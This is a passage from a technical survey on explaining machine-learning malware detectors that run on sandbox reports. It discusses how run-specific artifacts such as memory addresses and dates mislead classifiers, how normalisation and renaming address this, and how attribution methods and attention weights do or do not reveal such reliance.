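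To measure the effect of discarding fields, Trizna and colleagues trained *Nebula* with and without the filters. The training reports came from January 2022 and the test reports from April:

| Input | Tokenisation | F1, held-out January reports | F1, April reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole report | BPE | 0.988 | 0.750 |
| Whole report | Spaces | 0.990 | 0.728 |
| Selected fields | BPE | 0.985 | 0.914 |
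| Selected fields | Spaces | 0.987 | 0.907 |

The unfiltered versions scored slightly better on the January reports. A developer who had only those scores would have chosen the unfiltered versions and lost 16 to 18 points of F1 three months later. Trizna and colleagues attribute the loss to values specific to one execution, such as hashes and the starting addresses of memory segments.

This is plausible, but the filters removed many fields at once, so the experiment does not show which of them were harmful. Length may also have contributed, because other material in an unfiltered report can push API calls past *Nebula*'s 512-token limit. Because the comparison tests the choice of fields as well as the placeholders, the placeholders' own contribution remains unknown.

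Their other experiments concern how much detail to keep. API calls were the most useful single field, especially with their arguments, and adding file, registry and network records improved detection further. BPE had the highest F1 on the April reports, but splitting at spaces caught more malware at a false alarm rate of one in 1,000. Changing the vocabulary size between 30,000 and 70,000 tokens made little difference, but they measured this on held-out January reports, where the benefit of removing an artifact would not show.

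*Nebula* has no placeholder for memory addresses, so they remain in the arguments and return codes of the API calls. Many of these addresses rank among the most influential tokens when Trizna and colleagues try to explain the network's decisions.

Kaya and colleagues found a similar trade-off between sandboxes. They converted traces from two sandboxes and from real computers to a common format, keeping only the kinds of events that all three recorded. This moderately reduced a model's performance on the sandbox it was trained on but improved it on the other.

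### The cost of normalisation

The obvious next step is to replace every address with the same placeholder. *SoK* (2026), a survey of AI methods for working out how compiled programs function, describes this as already common for compiled code and gives the example of turning 0x401000 into "ADDR". *Behavior-Centric Malware Classification with Fine-Grained Malicious Logic Localization* (2026) does this with the memory addresses in malware code, and also masks large constants and strings, to keep its model from overfitting to details of individual samples.

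*What Malware Actually Does* (2026) goes further and removes all values. It turns each CAPE report into a graph of processes, API calls, files, registry keys and network connections, each labelled only by its type. The classifier uses 55 statistics of the graph, such as the ratio of registry keys to processes. It therefore cannot rely on a specific address, but it also cannot distinguish a letter from a system file. Lost log events, which misled Gwak and colleagues' forest, would still change the counts.

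An older system lets the analyst choose how much to remove. *A Malware Instruction Set for Behavior-Based Analysis* (Trinius, Willems and colleagues, 2009) orders the arguments of each call by how much they vary between runs of a program or between related samples. When a program loads a library, the call's name comes first, then the folder and file type, then the library's name and size, and finally its addresses. An analyst can cut the record off after any level. In a comparison of five malware families, call names alone made members of the same family look most alike, but also made some different families look alike. Adding the second level reduced this confusion.

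Trinius and colleagues leave out the number of a network socket (the operating system's identifier for a connection) because it has no further meaning. The number has no meaning by itself, but if a program opens two connections and then sends a file, only the socket number shows which server received it.

Handles and addresses also connect calls in this way. Ransomware often reads a document and writes the encrypted version back to the same file, while a backup program reads one file and writes to another. If every handle becomes "HANDLE", the two sequences look identical. The link may survive if the log repeats the file name at every call. But a block of memory usually has no name, so only its address shows that a program wrote code to it and later ran that code.

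Hou et al. (2025), in *A malware detection method with function parameters encoding and function dependency modeling*, try to recover such dependencies from the order of the calls. They replace each call's arguments with the label of a group of similar arguments, and a network then learns which calls tend to follow one another. The network can learn that programs open files before closing them, but not which of two open files a program closed.

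An address also indicates whether memory belongs to the program or to the kernel, the core of the operating system. On 32-bit Windows, the boundary is normally at 0x80000000. An encoding can easily keep this distinction without keeping the exact address. Qu and colleagues use the field name and the memory region together to select a slot in their hashing scheme, so user and kernel addresses normally go to different slots. A text-based system could use one placeholder for user addresses and another for kernel addresses, as *Nebula* does for private and public IP addresses.

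### Consistent renaming

Consistent renaming keeps the links between calls while removing the values. The first handle in a trace becomes H1 wherever it occurs, the second becomes H2, and the numbering starts again in the next trace. Here it is applied to three short sequences:

| Original calls | One placeholder | Consistent renaming |
|---|---|---|
| read 0x1a4, write 0x1a4 | read HANDLE, write HANDLE | read H1, write H1 |
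| read 0x2c8, write 0x2c8 | read HANDLE, write HANDLE | read H1, write H1 |
| read 0x1a4, write 0x1b0 | read HANDLE, write HANDLE | read H1, write H2 |

The first two sequences could come from two runs of the same program, and renaming makes them identical. The third records different behaviour, and only renaming removes the numbers while preserving that difference.

There seems to be no published test of consistent renaming on sandbox traces. The closest malware system is *Mal-Netminer* (2016), which uses the values of FileHandle and SectionHandle to find calls that depend on each other and connects them in a graph. The graph keeps these links but not the handle values. Because a graph is a different representation from a renamed sequence, this work is little evidence of how a network trained on renamed sequences would perform.

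The best evidence comes from source code, where variable names pose the same problem. Chirkova and Troshin (2020), in *A Simple Approach for Handling Out-of-Vocabulary Identifiers in Deep Learning*, trained transformers to find wrongly used variables and pick the right ones. With a vocabulary of the 1,000 most common names in Python code, replacing all other names with "unknown" gave 72.4% accuracy, while renaming them consistently as VAR1, VAR2 and so on gave 86.8%. Renaming practically every name this way still gave 81.9%, whereas using a single token for all names gave 0%.

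Keeping all 622,000 Python names in the vocabulary gave 80.2%, slightly less than a vocabulary of 50,000. Chirkova and Troshin explain that a rare name occurs too rarely for training to adjust its numbers much, while VAR1 occurs thousands of times. The same should be true of rare addresses, but the gain for malware would probably be smaller, because finding a misused variable depends almost entirely on which names are the same, while recognising malware depends on much else.

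Mostafa, Arefin and Mulder (2025), in *How Different Tokenization Algorithms Impact LLMs and Transformer Models*, tested renaming on actual addresses in compiled C functions. They replaced each distinct address with a numbered name (addr1, addr2 and so on) and trained language models to predict a function's parameters and return type. With Llama 3.2, accuracy rose for seven of the 13 tokenisers and fell for six. With BART, a smaller model, it rose for eight of ten, including one rise from 66.4% to 81.4%.

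Mostafa and colleagues also converted the remaining hexadecimal numbers to decimal, so some of these changes may be unrelated to the addresses. They compared renaming with the original addresses and not with a single placeholder, so the comparison does not show how much the links themselves contributed. Their test data also did not come from a differently configured machine, where removing run-specific values should help most.

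Sandbox traces would add a difficulty that source code does not have, because Windows reuses handle numbers. The handle 0x1a4 may refer to a document at the start of a trace and a registry key at the end. A renaming program would have to track every call that closes a handle and assign a new name when Windows reuses the number. If the logger has lost one of those calls, as happened in Gwak and colleagues' recordings, two unrelated objects will share a name.

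## How attribution methods assign credit to parts of a trace

Normalisation removes only the values that developers think to replace. *Nebula*, for example, still receives memory addresses. Analysts can find out whether a trained network uses such a value by computing attributions, which are numbers that indicate how much each input feature contributed to one prediction. A feature can be a token, a whole field or a count of events, depending on the encoding.

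Most methods compare the network's score for the trace, f(x), with its score for a baseline x′, a reference input that represents missing information, such as an empty report. They then divide the difference, f(x) − f(x′), among the features. There are several reasonable ways to divide it, and Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that all of them rely on assumptions.

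A small invented detector makes the methods easy to compare. It gives a score of 0.1 when nothing is present. The address 0x76520000, which it knows from its training malware, adds 0.6. A call to WriteProcessMemory, which malware often uses to insert code into another program, adds 0.2. If both occur, the score rises by a further 0.1:

score = 0.1 + 0.6a + 0.2w + 0.1aw

The variable a is 1 if the address is present and 0 if not, and w is 1 if the call is present and 0 if not. A trace that contains both gets a score of 1.0, which leaves 0.9 to divide between the address, which is an artifact, and the call, which is behaviour.

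### Gradients

The simplest method, gradient saliency, asks how fast the score would change if one feature changed slightly:

saliency_i = ∂f(x) / ∂x_i

Computing the gradient takes one forward and one backward pass through the network, so it needs very little compute. Analysts often multiply the gradient by the feature's value to get that feature's contribution. In the example, this gives the address 0.7 and the call 0.3. These add up to 1.0 instead of 0.9 because both include the 0.1 that the two features produce together.

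A token such as "0x76520000" is either in a trace or not, so it cannot change slightly. The method therefore computes a gradient for each number in the token's embedding, which is the row of numbers that the network substitutes for the token.

A gradient can also be zero for a feature that decided the output. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give an example with a single input:

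f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

Let x be the number of times a program calls WriteProcessMemory. A neural network can use ReLU, a common building block that leaves positive numbers as they are and turns negative ones into 0, to compute a score that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1. A program that calls WriteProcessMemory twice gets a score of 1, entirely because of those calls. But the curve is flat at x = 2, so the gradient is 0, and so is the gradient multiplied by the input.

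Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues propose, averages the gradient along a straight line from the baseline to the input:

IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂x_i dα

With a baseline of 0 calls, the line runs from 0 to 2. The gradient is 1 on the first half and 0 on the second, so it averages 0.5. The credit is therefore 2 × 0.5 = 1, which equals the whole change in the score.

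The credits always add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness. In the two-feature detector, the average gradient is 0.65 for the address and 0.25 for the call, which add up to 0.9.

Software replaces the integral with a sum over m evenly spaced points, each of which requires one gradient calculation. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the total within 5% of the right value, though a translation network needed up to 1,000. They advise developers to check the total and add points if it is inaccurate. For the program with two calls, 20 points give a credit of 0.90, and 300 give 0.993.

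They also argued that integrated gradients is the only method of its kind with certain desirable properties. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that later work found counterexamples to this claim, and gives four other sets of conditions that only integrated gradients satisfies.

### Shapley values and SHAP

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide the winnings of a team among its members. The method adds the features one at a time, records how much each raises the score, and averages over every possible order. With two features there are two orders:

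| Order | Credit to the address | Credit to WriteProcessMemory |
|---|---|---|
| Address first | 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 | 1.0 − 0.7 = 0.3 |
| Call first | 1.0 − 0.3 = 0.7 | 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 |
| Average | 0.65 | 0.25 |

The credits sum to 0.9, the full change from 0.1 to 1.0. Whichever feature comes second receives the extra 0.1, so averaging splits it equally.

For n features, let v(S) be the score when only the features in the set S are present. The credit for feature i is then

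φ_i = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ], summed over all sets S that leave out i

The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. In the example, S is either empty or contains the other feature, and each case has a weight of one half.

In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) showed that among methods that give each feature a single additive credit, only Shapley values have all three of these properties: the credits add up to the model's output, an absent feature gets no credit, and a feature's credit never falls if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination with other features. They called their version SHAP.

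An exact calculation needs the score for every set of features. *Nebula* receives 512 tokens, which gives 2⁵¹², or about 10¹⁵⁴, sets. Sampling random orders of the tokens is one alternative, but even a single order takes about 512 runs of the network.

Kernel SHAP, another approximation, fits a linear model to the scores of a sample of sets. It gives each set the weight

π(S) = (n − 1) / [ C(n, |S|) · |S| · (n − |S|) ]

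where C(n, |S|) is the number of sets of that size. With four features, a set of one or three gets a weight of 0.25 and a set of two gets 0.125. The weight is infinite for the empty and the full set, which forces the linear model to match those two scores exactly. In the example, the address alone suggests a credit of 0.6 and the call alone 0.2. The total must be 0.9, so the best fit divides the missing 0.1 equally and again arrives at 0.65 and 0.25.

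Shapley values and integrated gradients can give the same input different credit. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a function that outputs the smaller of two inputs. Both inputs have a baseline of 0, and their actual values are 1 and 3, so the output rises from 0 to 1. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the first input, because it is the smaller one along the straight line from the baseline to the actual values. Shapley values give each input half the credit, because the output stays at 0 until both inputs are set to their actual values. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer to the other is somewhat subjective.

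### Local surrogate models

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations) approximates the network near one input with a much simpler model. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed it to work with any classifier. For a trace, an analyst could randomly remove tokens to create many altered copies, run the network on each, and fit a linear model g that minimises

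Σ π(z) · [ f(z) − g(z) ]² + Ω(g)

Each z is an altered copy of the trace. The weight π(z) is larger for copies that resemble the original, and the penalty Ω(g) keeps the linear model g simple. Each coefficient of g is the credit assigned to one feature. It describes how removing that feature from traces like this one changes the score, on average.

The choice of weights affects the result. Suppose the full trace gets a weight of 1, a copy with one feature removed 0.5, and a copy with both removed 0.25. Without a penalty, the best fit for the two-feature detector is

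g = 0.056 + 0.667a + 0.267w

The credits add up to 0.93 instead of 0.9, and g gives the original trace a score of 0.989 instead of 1.0. Lundberg and Lee chose Kernel SHAP's weights to avoid such mismatches, whereas they describe LIME's weights as heuristic.

LIME runs the network once per copy. Too few copies make the result unreliable, because another random sample may produce different credits. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns users not to overlook this kind of uncertainty. Like a gradient, LIME can also miss a decisive feature where the network's output is flat, if all the copies lie in that region.

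An early application to malware was *Dynamic Analysis of Executables to Detect and Characterize Malware*, by Smith, Ingram and colleagues (2017). They counted how often each of 14,483 programs made each system call, trained a random forest on the counts, and explained its predictions with LIME. They also trained neural networks on the order of the calls but did not explain their predictions, noting that explanation methods for sequences were less established.

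### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the network's output and passes it backward, layer by layer, until it reaches the input. Each neuron divides its relevance R_j among the neurons that feed into it, in proportion to what they contributed:

R_i = Σ_j [ x_i w_ij / Σ_k x_k w_kj ] · R_j

Here x_i is the activity of neuron i and w_ij is the strength of its connection to neuron j. If two inputs contribute 3 and −1 to a neuron with a relevance of 1, they receive relevances of 1.5 and −0.5. Total relevance is conserved from layer to layer. The method takes about as much computation as a single gradient.

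The division becomes unstable when contributions nearly cancel. Inputs of 3 and −2.99 would receive 300 and −299. A common remedy is to add a small number ε to the denominator. With ε = 0.1, the two inputs receive about 27.3 and −27.2, but these sum to only 0.09 instead of 1, so most of the relevance is lost. Another variant favours positive contributions over negative ones. *RelP* (2025) lists these as options to choose between according to what the analyst wants to emphasise, so a token's LRP score depends on the variant chosen.

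The credit also depends on how the network computes its output. Suppose two networks both compute x₁ − 1 − x₂ and replace negative results with 0. The first subtracts the 1 at the end, while the second subtracts it from x₁ at the start. For x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1, both output 1. The rule above assigns x₁ and x₂ credits of 1.5 and −0.5 in the first network but 2 and −1 in the second. Sundararajan and colleagues use this pair to argue against LRP, since two networks that always give the same output should have the same explanation. Integrated gradients assigns the same credits in both.

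The difference arises from the constant 1, which the rule leaves out when it divides relevance. Briguglio and Saad (2020), in *Interpreting Machine Learning Malware Detectors Which Leverage N-gram Analysis*, omitted such constants from their network to make it easier to interpret. The network sorted 10,896 malware files into nine families according to which of 9,980 six-byte sequences each file contained. Briguglio and Saad used LRP to find the sequences that mattered most.

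Transformers need extra rules because their attention weights depend on the input. *XAI for Transformers* (2022) treats these weights as fixed while passing relevance back, so a token gets credit for the information carried forward from it but not for its effect on the weights. In *Revisiting LRP*, Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025) point out that earlier rules also ignored positional encodings, which mark each token's place in the sequence, and that this broke conservation. For a trace, ignoring them could hide the importance of call order.

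### What it means for a feature to be absent

Every method except the plain gradient needs a way to represent a missing feature. LRP has one too, although its formula has no explicit baseline. Lundberg and Lee note that LRP is equivalent to a related method, DeepLIFT, with every neuron's reference activity set to zero.

For images, a black picture is a common baseline. A trace has no obvious equivalent. Analysts can choose among several:

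- An empty report. Trizna and colleagues use an empty JSON file to represent the absence of any behaviour.
- A padding token, which normally fills the unused positions after a short trace. If malware often quits early in the sandbox, the network may have learned that padding is a sign of malware, and the baseline is then not neutral.
- An embedding of zeros. It corresponds to no real token, but Sundararajan and colleagues found that it works well for text, because training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings.
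- The value of the same field in another trace. Each value is then realistic, though the combination may not be.

Deleting a token also causes problems. Every later token moves forward one position, and if the trace is longer than the network's 512-token window, a new token enters at the end of the window.

When the replacement comes from other traces, v(S) is usually an average over many of them. Sarpong and Commey distinguish two ways to take it:

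- draw the missing values from any trace: v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X′_rest) ]
- use only traces that share the known values: v(S) = E[ f(X) | X_S = x_S ]

Lundberg and Lee define SHAP values using the model's expected output conditional on the known features, but they often approximate it by sampling the other features independently of the known ones. This approximation can mislead when features depend on each other, as ModuleHandle and FunctionAddress do.

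The baseline can decide whether an artifact shows up at all. The following table gives the Shapley values for the same trace and the same detector with three baselines:

| Baseline | Score of the baseline | Credit to the address | Credit to WriteProcessMemory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty report | 0.1 | 0.65 | 0.25 |
| Malware from the same snapshot, without the call | 0.7 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Equal mix of the two | 0.4 | 0.325 | 0.275 |

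In the second row, the baseline also contains the address, so replacing the program's address with the baseline's does not change the score. The calculation is correct, but it explains only why this program scores higher than other malware from the same sandbox. An analyst who took it as the full explanation would conclude that the detector relies only on behaviour. Finding an artifact requires a baseline without it, such as a trace from another machine.

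Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that scores near zero and carries no information. Harmless traces often score near zero but still carry information. If they all come from one machine, the address they contain in place of 0x76520000 may itself lower the score, and part of the credit for 0x76520000 would then reflect the absence of that other address.

### From tokens to fields and datasets

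An analyst usually wants to know how much a field such as ModuleHandle contributed, but the network may have received the field's value as several tokens. The first step is to combine the attributions across each token's embedding into one score per token. Trizna and colleagues take the mean, which ranks tokens in the same order as the sum would, but the scores no longer add up to the change in output.

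The next step is to add the scores of the field's tokens. If "0x76", "52" and "0000" have credits of 0.30, 0.15 and −0.05, the address gets 0.40. Adding is reasonable for methods with completeness, because no credit is lost or counted twice, but it does not always give the same result as treating the field as one feature from the start.

Suppose the two-feature detector recognises the address only if all three pieces are present. Shapley values divide the 0.6 equally among the three pieces, and the extra 0.1 equally among the pieces and the call, which are all needed for it. Each piece gets 0.2 + 0.025 = 0.225, so the address gets 0.675 and the call 0.225. When the address was a single feature, it got 0.65 and the call got 0.25. Splitting a field into more pieces gives it a larger share of any joint effect, even though the detector has not changed. Analysts can avoid this by removing and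 restoring whole fields when they compute the scores, which also takes far fewer runs of the network.

To describe a model in general, researchers average the scores over many traces. Positive and negative scores can then cancel:

| | Trace 1 | Trace 2 | Trace 3 | Trace 4 | Mean | Mean of absolute values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Address piece "0x76" | 0.4 | 0.4 | −0.4 | −0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| WriteProcessMemory | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

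The address piece seems irrelevant by the ordinary mean, although it has the largest effect on every trace. Briguglio and Saad averaged absolute relevances because a byte sequence can count towards one malware family and against another. Qu and colleagues likewise summed the absolute SHAP values of each token.

Absolute values hide the direction of a token's effect. A token with a high total may push the network's output towards malware or towards benign. A sum also grows with the number of occurrences, so a field name that appears 100 times with a score of 0.01 each time reaches 1.0 and outranks a token that appears once with a score of 0.6. Reporting the signed mean, the absolute mean and the number of occurrences together would avoid most of this confusion.

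Averaging within groups can also show differences that an overall average would hide. Smith and colleagues averaged LIME scores separately for malware their forest caught and malware it missed. The three most important features were the same in both groups, but the fourth and fifth differed, and for the missed malware they pushed the prediction towards "harmless".

Trizna and colleagues averaged token scores over 1,000 programs per class, then scaled them so that the top token in each class scored 1.00. The scaled scores rank tokens within a class, but the top tokens for ransomware and Trojans both score 1.00 even if their effects on the output are very different.

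### Finding a small part of a report that is enough

A complete sandbox report is often too large for a list of scores to be useful. The Cuckoo sandbox reports that Pevný and colleagues explained had 99,000 nodes on average, each a single value or a group of values in the JSON structure. They searched for the smallest part of a report that still gets the same prediction, rather than giving every node a share of the credit. The same search had exposed their network's reliance on dates.

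Their network has the same tree structure as a report. Pevný and Somol (2017) had used this idea in *Discriminative models for multi-instance problems with tree-structure* to detect infected computers from network traffic. The network computes a row of numbers for each value, combines these into a row for each group, and continues up to the top of the report. If a part is missing, the network substitutes default numbers that it learned in training. These defaults define what "absent" means and make a fragment of a report a valid input. Pevný and colleagues also made sure that an empty report got a negative prediction, because otherwise an empty report would have been enough to explain any positive prediction.

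Testing every possible part is out of the question, so the search takes shortcuts:

1. Rank the nodes by their likely importance.
2. Starting with an empty report, add nodes in that order until the network's confidence reaches a set threshold.
3. Try removing the added nodes one at a time, in random order, and leave out any that turn out to be unnecessary. Repeat until none can go.

Pevný and colleagues tried several methods for the ranking, including gradients and Banzhaf values. A node's Banzhaf value is the average score of random parts of the trace that contain it minus the average score of those that do not. In the two-feature detector, the address has a Banzhaf value of 0.85 − 0.20 = 0.65, the same as its Shapley value. The two values can differ when there are more features, but they found the difference negligible for their search.

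The largest saving comes from working level by level. The search first decides which main sections of the report it needs, keeping or dropping each with everything inside it. It then repeats this within the sections that remain. A single test can thus eliminate thousands of nodes. The table shows averages for 60 reports, with each search running on one processor thread:

| Search | Time | Runs of the network | Values in the explanation |
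|---|---|---|---|
| Level by level, ranked by gradient | 38 s | 2,686 | 1.56 |
| Level by level, ranked by Banzhaf value | 101 s | 595 | 1.33 |
| Level by level, best addition at each step | 500 s | 170,459 | 1.16 |
| All values at once, ranked by Banzhaf value | 2,689 s | 11,554 | 5.07 |
| All values at once, best addition at each step | 8,375 s | 72,064 | 1.00 |
| GNN Explainer | 413 s | 984 | 70.24 |

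The slowest search took over two hours per report, so Pevný and colleagues ran it on only 43 reports, which were smaller on average (38,000 nodes). GNN Explainer, an existing method for networks that process graphs, returned about 70 values per report, too many to identify a cause clearly.

A plain gradient does well here despite its weaknesses, because it only determines the order in which the search tries parts of the trace. The search then uses the network to check whether the selected part is enough. Pevný and colleagues confirmed this on artificial data in which they had planted the patterns that determined the label. With a random ranking, the level-by-level search returned an average of 4.39 superfluous values, which the removal step reduced to 0.28. With gradients, the average was 0.42 before the removal step and 0.17 after it.

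The search finds a part of the report that is sufficient for the prediction but may not be necessary. If two artifacts are each sufficient, the search returns one and drops the other. For one Cuckoo report, it returned the time the virtual machine shut down and dropped the time the analysis started. Removing only the start time would therefore have left the network with another date to use.

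## What attention weights show and do not show

Attribution methods need extra calculations after training, whereas a network with an attention layer already computes a weight for every position each time it classifies a trace. Researchers often colour the words of a report according to these weights and present the picture as an explanation. But a weight measures only how much a position counts in the attention layer's weighted sum, which is narrower than the token's importance to the classification.

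### What a weight measures

An attention layer mixes the information from many positions into one row of numbers. One common version has three steps:

u_t = tanh(W h_t + b)

α_t = exp(u_t · c) / Σ_j exp(u_j · c)

r = Σ_t α_t h_t

Here h_t is the hidden state at position t, the row of numbers that the earlier layers computed there. Training sets the values of W, b and c. The product u_t · c is larger when a position matches the pattern stored in c, and the second step turns these products into positive weights that add up to 1. The rest of the network takes the mixture r as input.

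The weight α_t is therefore the share of h_t in the mixture. Its effect on the score also depends on what h_t contains and on how the next layer uses it. Suppose an invented trace has three tokens and the next layer simply multiplies and adds:

| Token | u_t · c | Weight | Effect of the hidden state at full weight | Contribution to the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| createfile | 2 | 0.67 | 0.1 | 0.07 |
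| 0x76520000 | 1 | 0.24 | 2.0 | 0.49 |
| exitprocess | 0 | 0.09 | −1.0 | −0.09 |

A heatmap of the attention weights would highlight "createfile", although the address contributes seven times as much. It also would not show that "exitprocess" lowers the score, because attention weights are never negative.

If a recurrent layer comes before the attention layer, the attention weights apply to hidden states rather than to individual tokens. The hidden state at "createfile" then carries information from the tokens around it, possibly including the address, so a high weight there may reflect those tokens.

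### Neurlux

*Neurlux* (Jindal, Salls and colleagues, 2019) was an early and influential use of attention on sandbox reports. It treated each report as a document, stripped out the JSON brackets and kept the 10,000 most common words. Its network has a convolutional layer, then two LSTMs, each followed by an attention layer. The first attention layer weights the words within each sentence, and the second weights the sentences within the report. A word with a weight of 0.5 in a sentence with a weight of 0.1 therefore has a total weight of 0.05.

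Jindal and colleagues compared Neurlux with several other models, including one that takes the report byte by byte and passes it through convolutional layers. They trained every model on reports from a security vendor's sandbox, covering 42,000 Windows programs, half of them malicious. They then tested the models on a second collection of about 27,500 programs, and on reports that the Cuckoo sandbox had produced for the first collection:

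| Model | Own data | Second collection | Cuckoo reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-level network | 91.4% | 69.8% | 62.7% |
| Neurlux | 96.8% | 87.0% | 86.7% |
| Five networks combined, one per kind of record | 98.0% | 84.3% | 78.0% |
| Counts of each kind of event | 93.5% | 77.8% | not tested |
| MalDy, an earlier system based on word frequencies | 89.2% | 55% | 40% |

Guessing would score 50%, since both collections are half malware. The last column is the most relevant to artifacts, because it uses the same programs as the first column and only the recording differs. The byte-level network lost 29 points there and Neurlux lost 10. Some of this loss may come from the format, because the two sandboxes use different names for the same thing, such as "loaded_libraries" and "dll_loaded".

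Jindal and colleagues computed the byte-level network's gradient saliency to find out why it transferred badly. The bytes with the largest gradients often belonged to file hashes, library names, file names and library addresses. For Neurlux, they looked at the attention weights instead and found high weights on file operations and API calls. They concluded that Neurlux had learned more general features.

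Their main example is a malicious program, sample 234, which the byte-level network classified as harmless. The most salient part of its report included these values:

```
mutex_name    = Local SM0:5332:168:WilStaging_02
start_address = 0x73c40000
end_address   = 0x73e9c000
```

A mutex is an object that programs use to coordinate access to a shared resource. The 5332 in the mutex's name is probably a process number, and the two addresses mark where a library began and ended in memory. Some of the highest saliency fell on fragments of field names, such as "end" and part of "address", which are the same in every report. Neurlux classified the program correctly, with its highest weights on a few API calls.

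Jindal and colleagues changed both the model and the explanation method, so either could account for the contrast. Saliency can highlight any byte, whereas attention in Neurlux can highlight only whole words from its vocabulary, which excludes a hash that occurs in one report. Saliency might have highlighted library addresses in Neurlux too, if they were common enough to be in the vocabulary. Computing saliency for both networks would have shown whether the difference came from the model or the method. The accuracy figures do not depend on an explanation method, so they are better evidence that Neurlux relies less on one sandbox's reports.

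Jindal and colleagues also list words with high weights in the first few samples they examined. These include "ntqueryinformationprocess", a call that retrieves information about a process, and "startup" and "programs", which suggest that the malware arranges to start with Windows. They explain why these words make sense, but they don't explain "virus total", which is also on the list. VirusTotal is a service that checks files with many antivirus products. If the words came from a section of scan results, the network may have been copying other products' verdicts. Bošanský and colleagues removed this leak from their reduced reports.

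For 100 malicious samples, Jindal and colleagues counted which kinds of record supplied the ten words with the most attention. They had also trained separate networks on most of these kinds of record alone:

| Kind of record | Count among the top words | Accuracy when used alone |
|---|---|---|
| File operations | 831 | 97.8% |
| API calls | 305 | 86.5% |
| Network | 107 | not reported |
| Loaded libraries | 95 | 96.0% |
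| Mutexes | 72 | 80.8% |
| Registry | 20 | 94.4% |

The counts add up to 1,430, but ten words from each of 100 samples would give only 1,000. Some words may have been counted under several headings, but the paper does not explain the difference, so the counts cannot be converted to percentages.

File operations come first in both columns, which Jindal and colleagues take as a sign that attention found the most useful records. The rest of the table supports this much less. Registry records have the lowest count, yet on their own they gave better accuracy than API calls. The full network may not have needed the registry records because it could get the same information elsewhere, or it may have used them in a way the weights do not reflect.

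### The debate in language research

In 2019, researchers who work on text classifiers began to test whether attention explains a prediction. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) argued that if it does, attention should agree with other measures of importance, and different weights should lead to a different prediction.

In their first test, Jain and Wallace ranked words by attention and by gradient, then compared the two rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 if they put every pair of words in the same order and 0 if they are unrelated. For negative film reviews, τ averaged 0.44, so the rankings agreed on about 72% of pairs. For newsgroup posts about baseball, it averaged 0.07, or about 54% of pairs. These networks had an LSTM before the attention layer. When Jain and Wallace instead used a layer that processes each word separately, τ rose to 0.67 for the reviews and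 0.79 for the posts. Much of the disagreement therefore seems to come from the LSTM, which mixes information between positions before attention weights them.

For the second test, they kept the hidden states fixed and changed the weights. They first shuffled the weights at random, which often made little difference to the output. They then searched for weights that were as different as possible from the originals but changed the output by no more than 0.01. In one negative review, the original weights emphasised "waste", while an alternative set emphasised "was" and gave the same score, 0.01. A reader who saw only the alternative weights would have drawn a different conclusion about why the network classified the review as negative.

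In one exception, shuffling the attention weights changed the output considerably when a network had recognised from hospital notes that a patient had diabetes. Jain and Wallace suggest that a few words in such notes are almost enough to determine the answer.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the first set of results but objected to the second. Jain and Wallace had chosen new weights separately for each text, whereas in a working network the same trained layers compute the weights for every text. An average film review has 179 words and the output is a single number, so it is unsurprising that many sets of weights give the same answer. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention can provide one explanation without being the only one.

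"Attention is not not Explanation" (Wiegreffe and Pinter, 2019) first tested whether text classifiers needed attention by retraining them with the same weight on every word. On news articles, F1 hardly changed, from 0.964 to 0.960, so changing the weights in that task could not have shown much about whether attention explains predictions. F1 fell from 0.775 to 0.706 when the task was to identify diabetes from hospital discharge summaries.

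Next, they trained a single network to imitate the original's predictions on all texts while making its attention weights as different as possible. On film reviews, the new network had clearly different weights and an F1 score of 0.906, against 0.902 for the original. But the weights could not differ as much as Jain and Wallace's search had suggested.

They then tested whether the two sets of weights were equally informative. They gave each set to a simple network that processes every word without its neighbours and has to use the weights it receives. The table gives its F1:

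| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Short film reviews | Long film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original LSTM network | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Network trained to differ | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights helped in every task, so they contain information about which words matter. The alternative weights were much worse in three of the four tasks. The exception was anaemia, where the alternative weights in this test had stayed closer to the originals. Even so, an LSTM network can make nearly the same predictions with quite different attention. Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore distinguish a plausible explanation, which makes sense to a person, from a faithful one, which describes how the network reached its output. They warn against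 treating attention as the only faithful explanation.

An analyst looking for artifacts needs an explanation that is faithful to the classifier. One that is only plausible may be worse than none, because analysts expect malware detection to depend on file operations and API calls and will readily believe an explanation that highlights them.

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) tested the hierarchical attention network, the design from which Neurlux takes its two attention layers. They set the weight of one sentence to zero, rescaled the others to add up to 1 and checked whether the predicted class changed. Removing the sentence with the highest weight changed it for 14.4% of film reviews, compared with 3.6% for a random sentence. Attention weights therefore carry some information about which sentences affect the decision, but the network usually reached the same decision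 without its top-ranked sentence.

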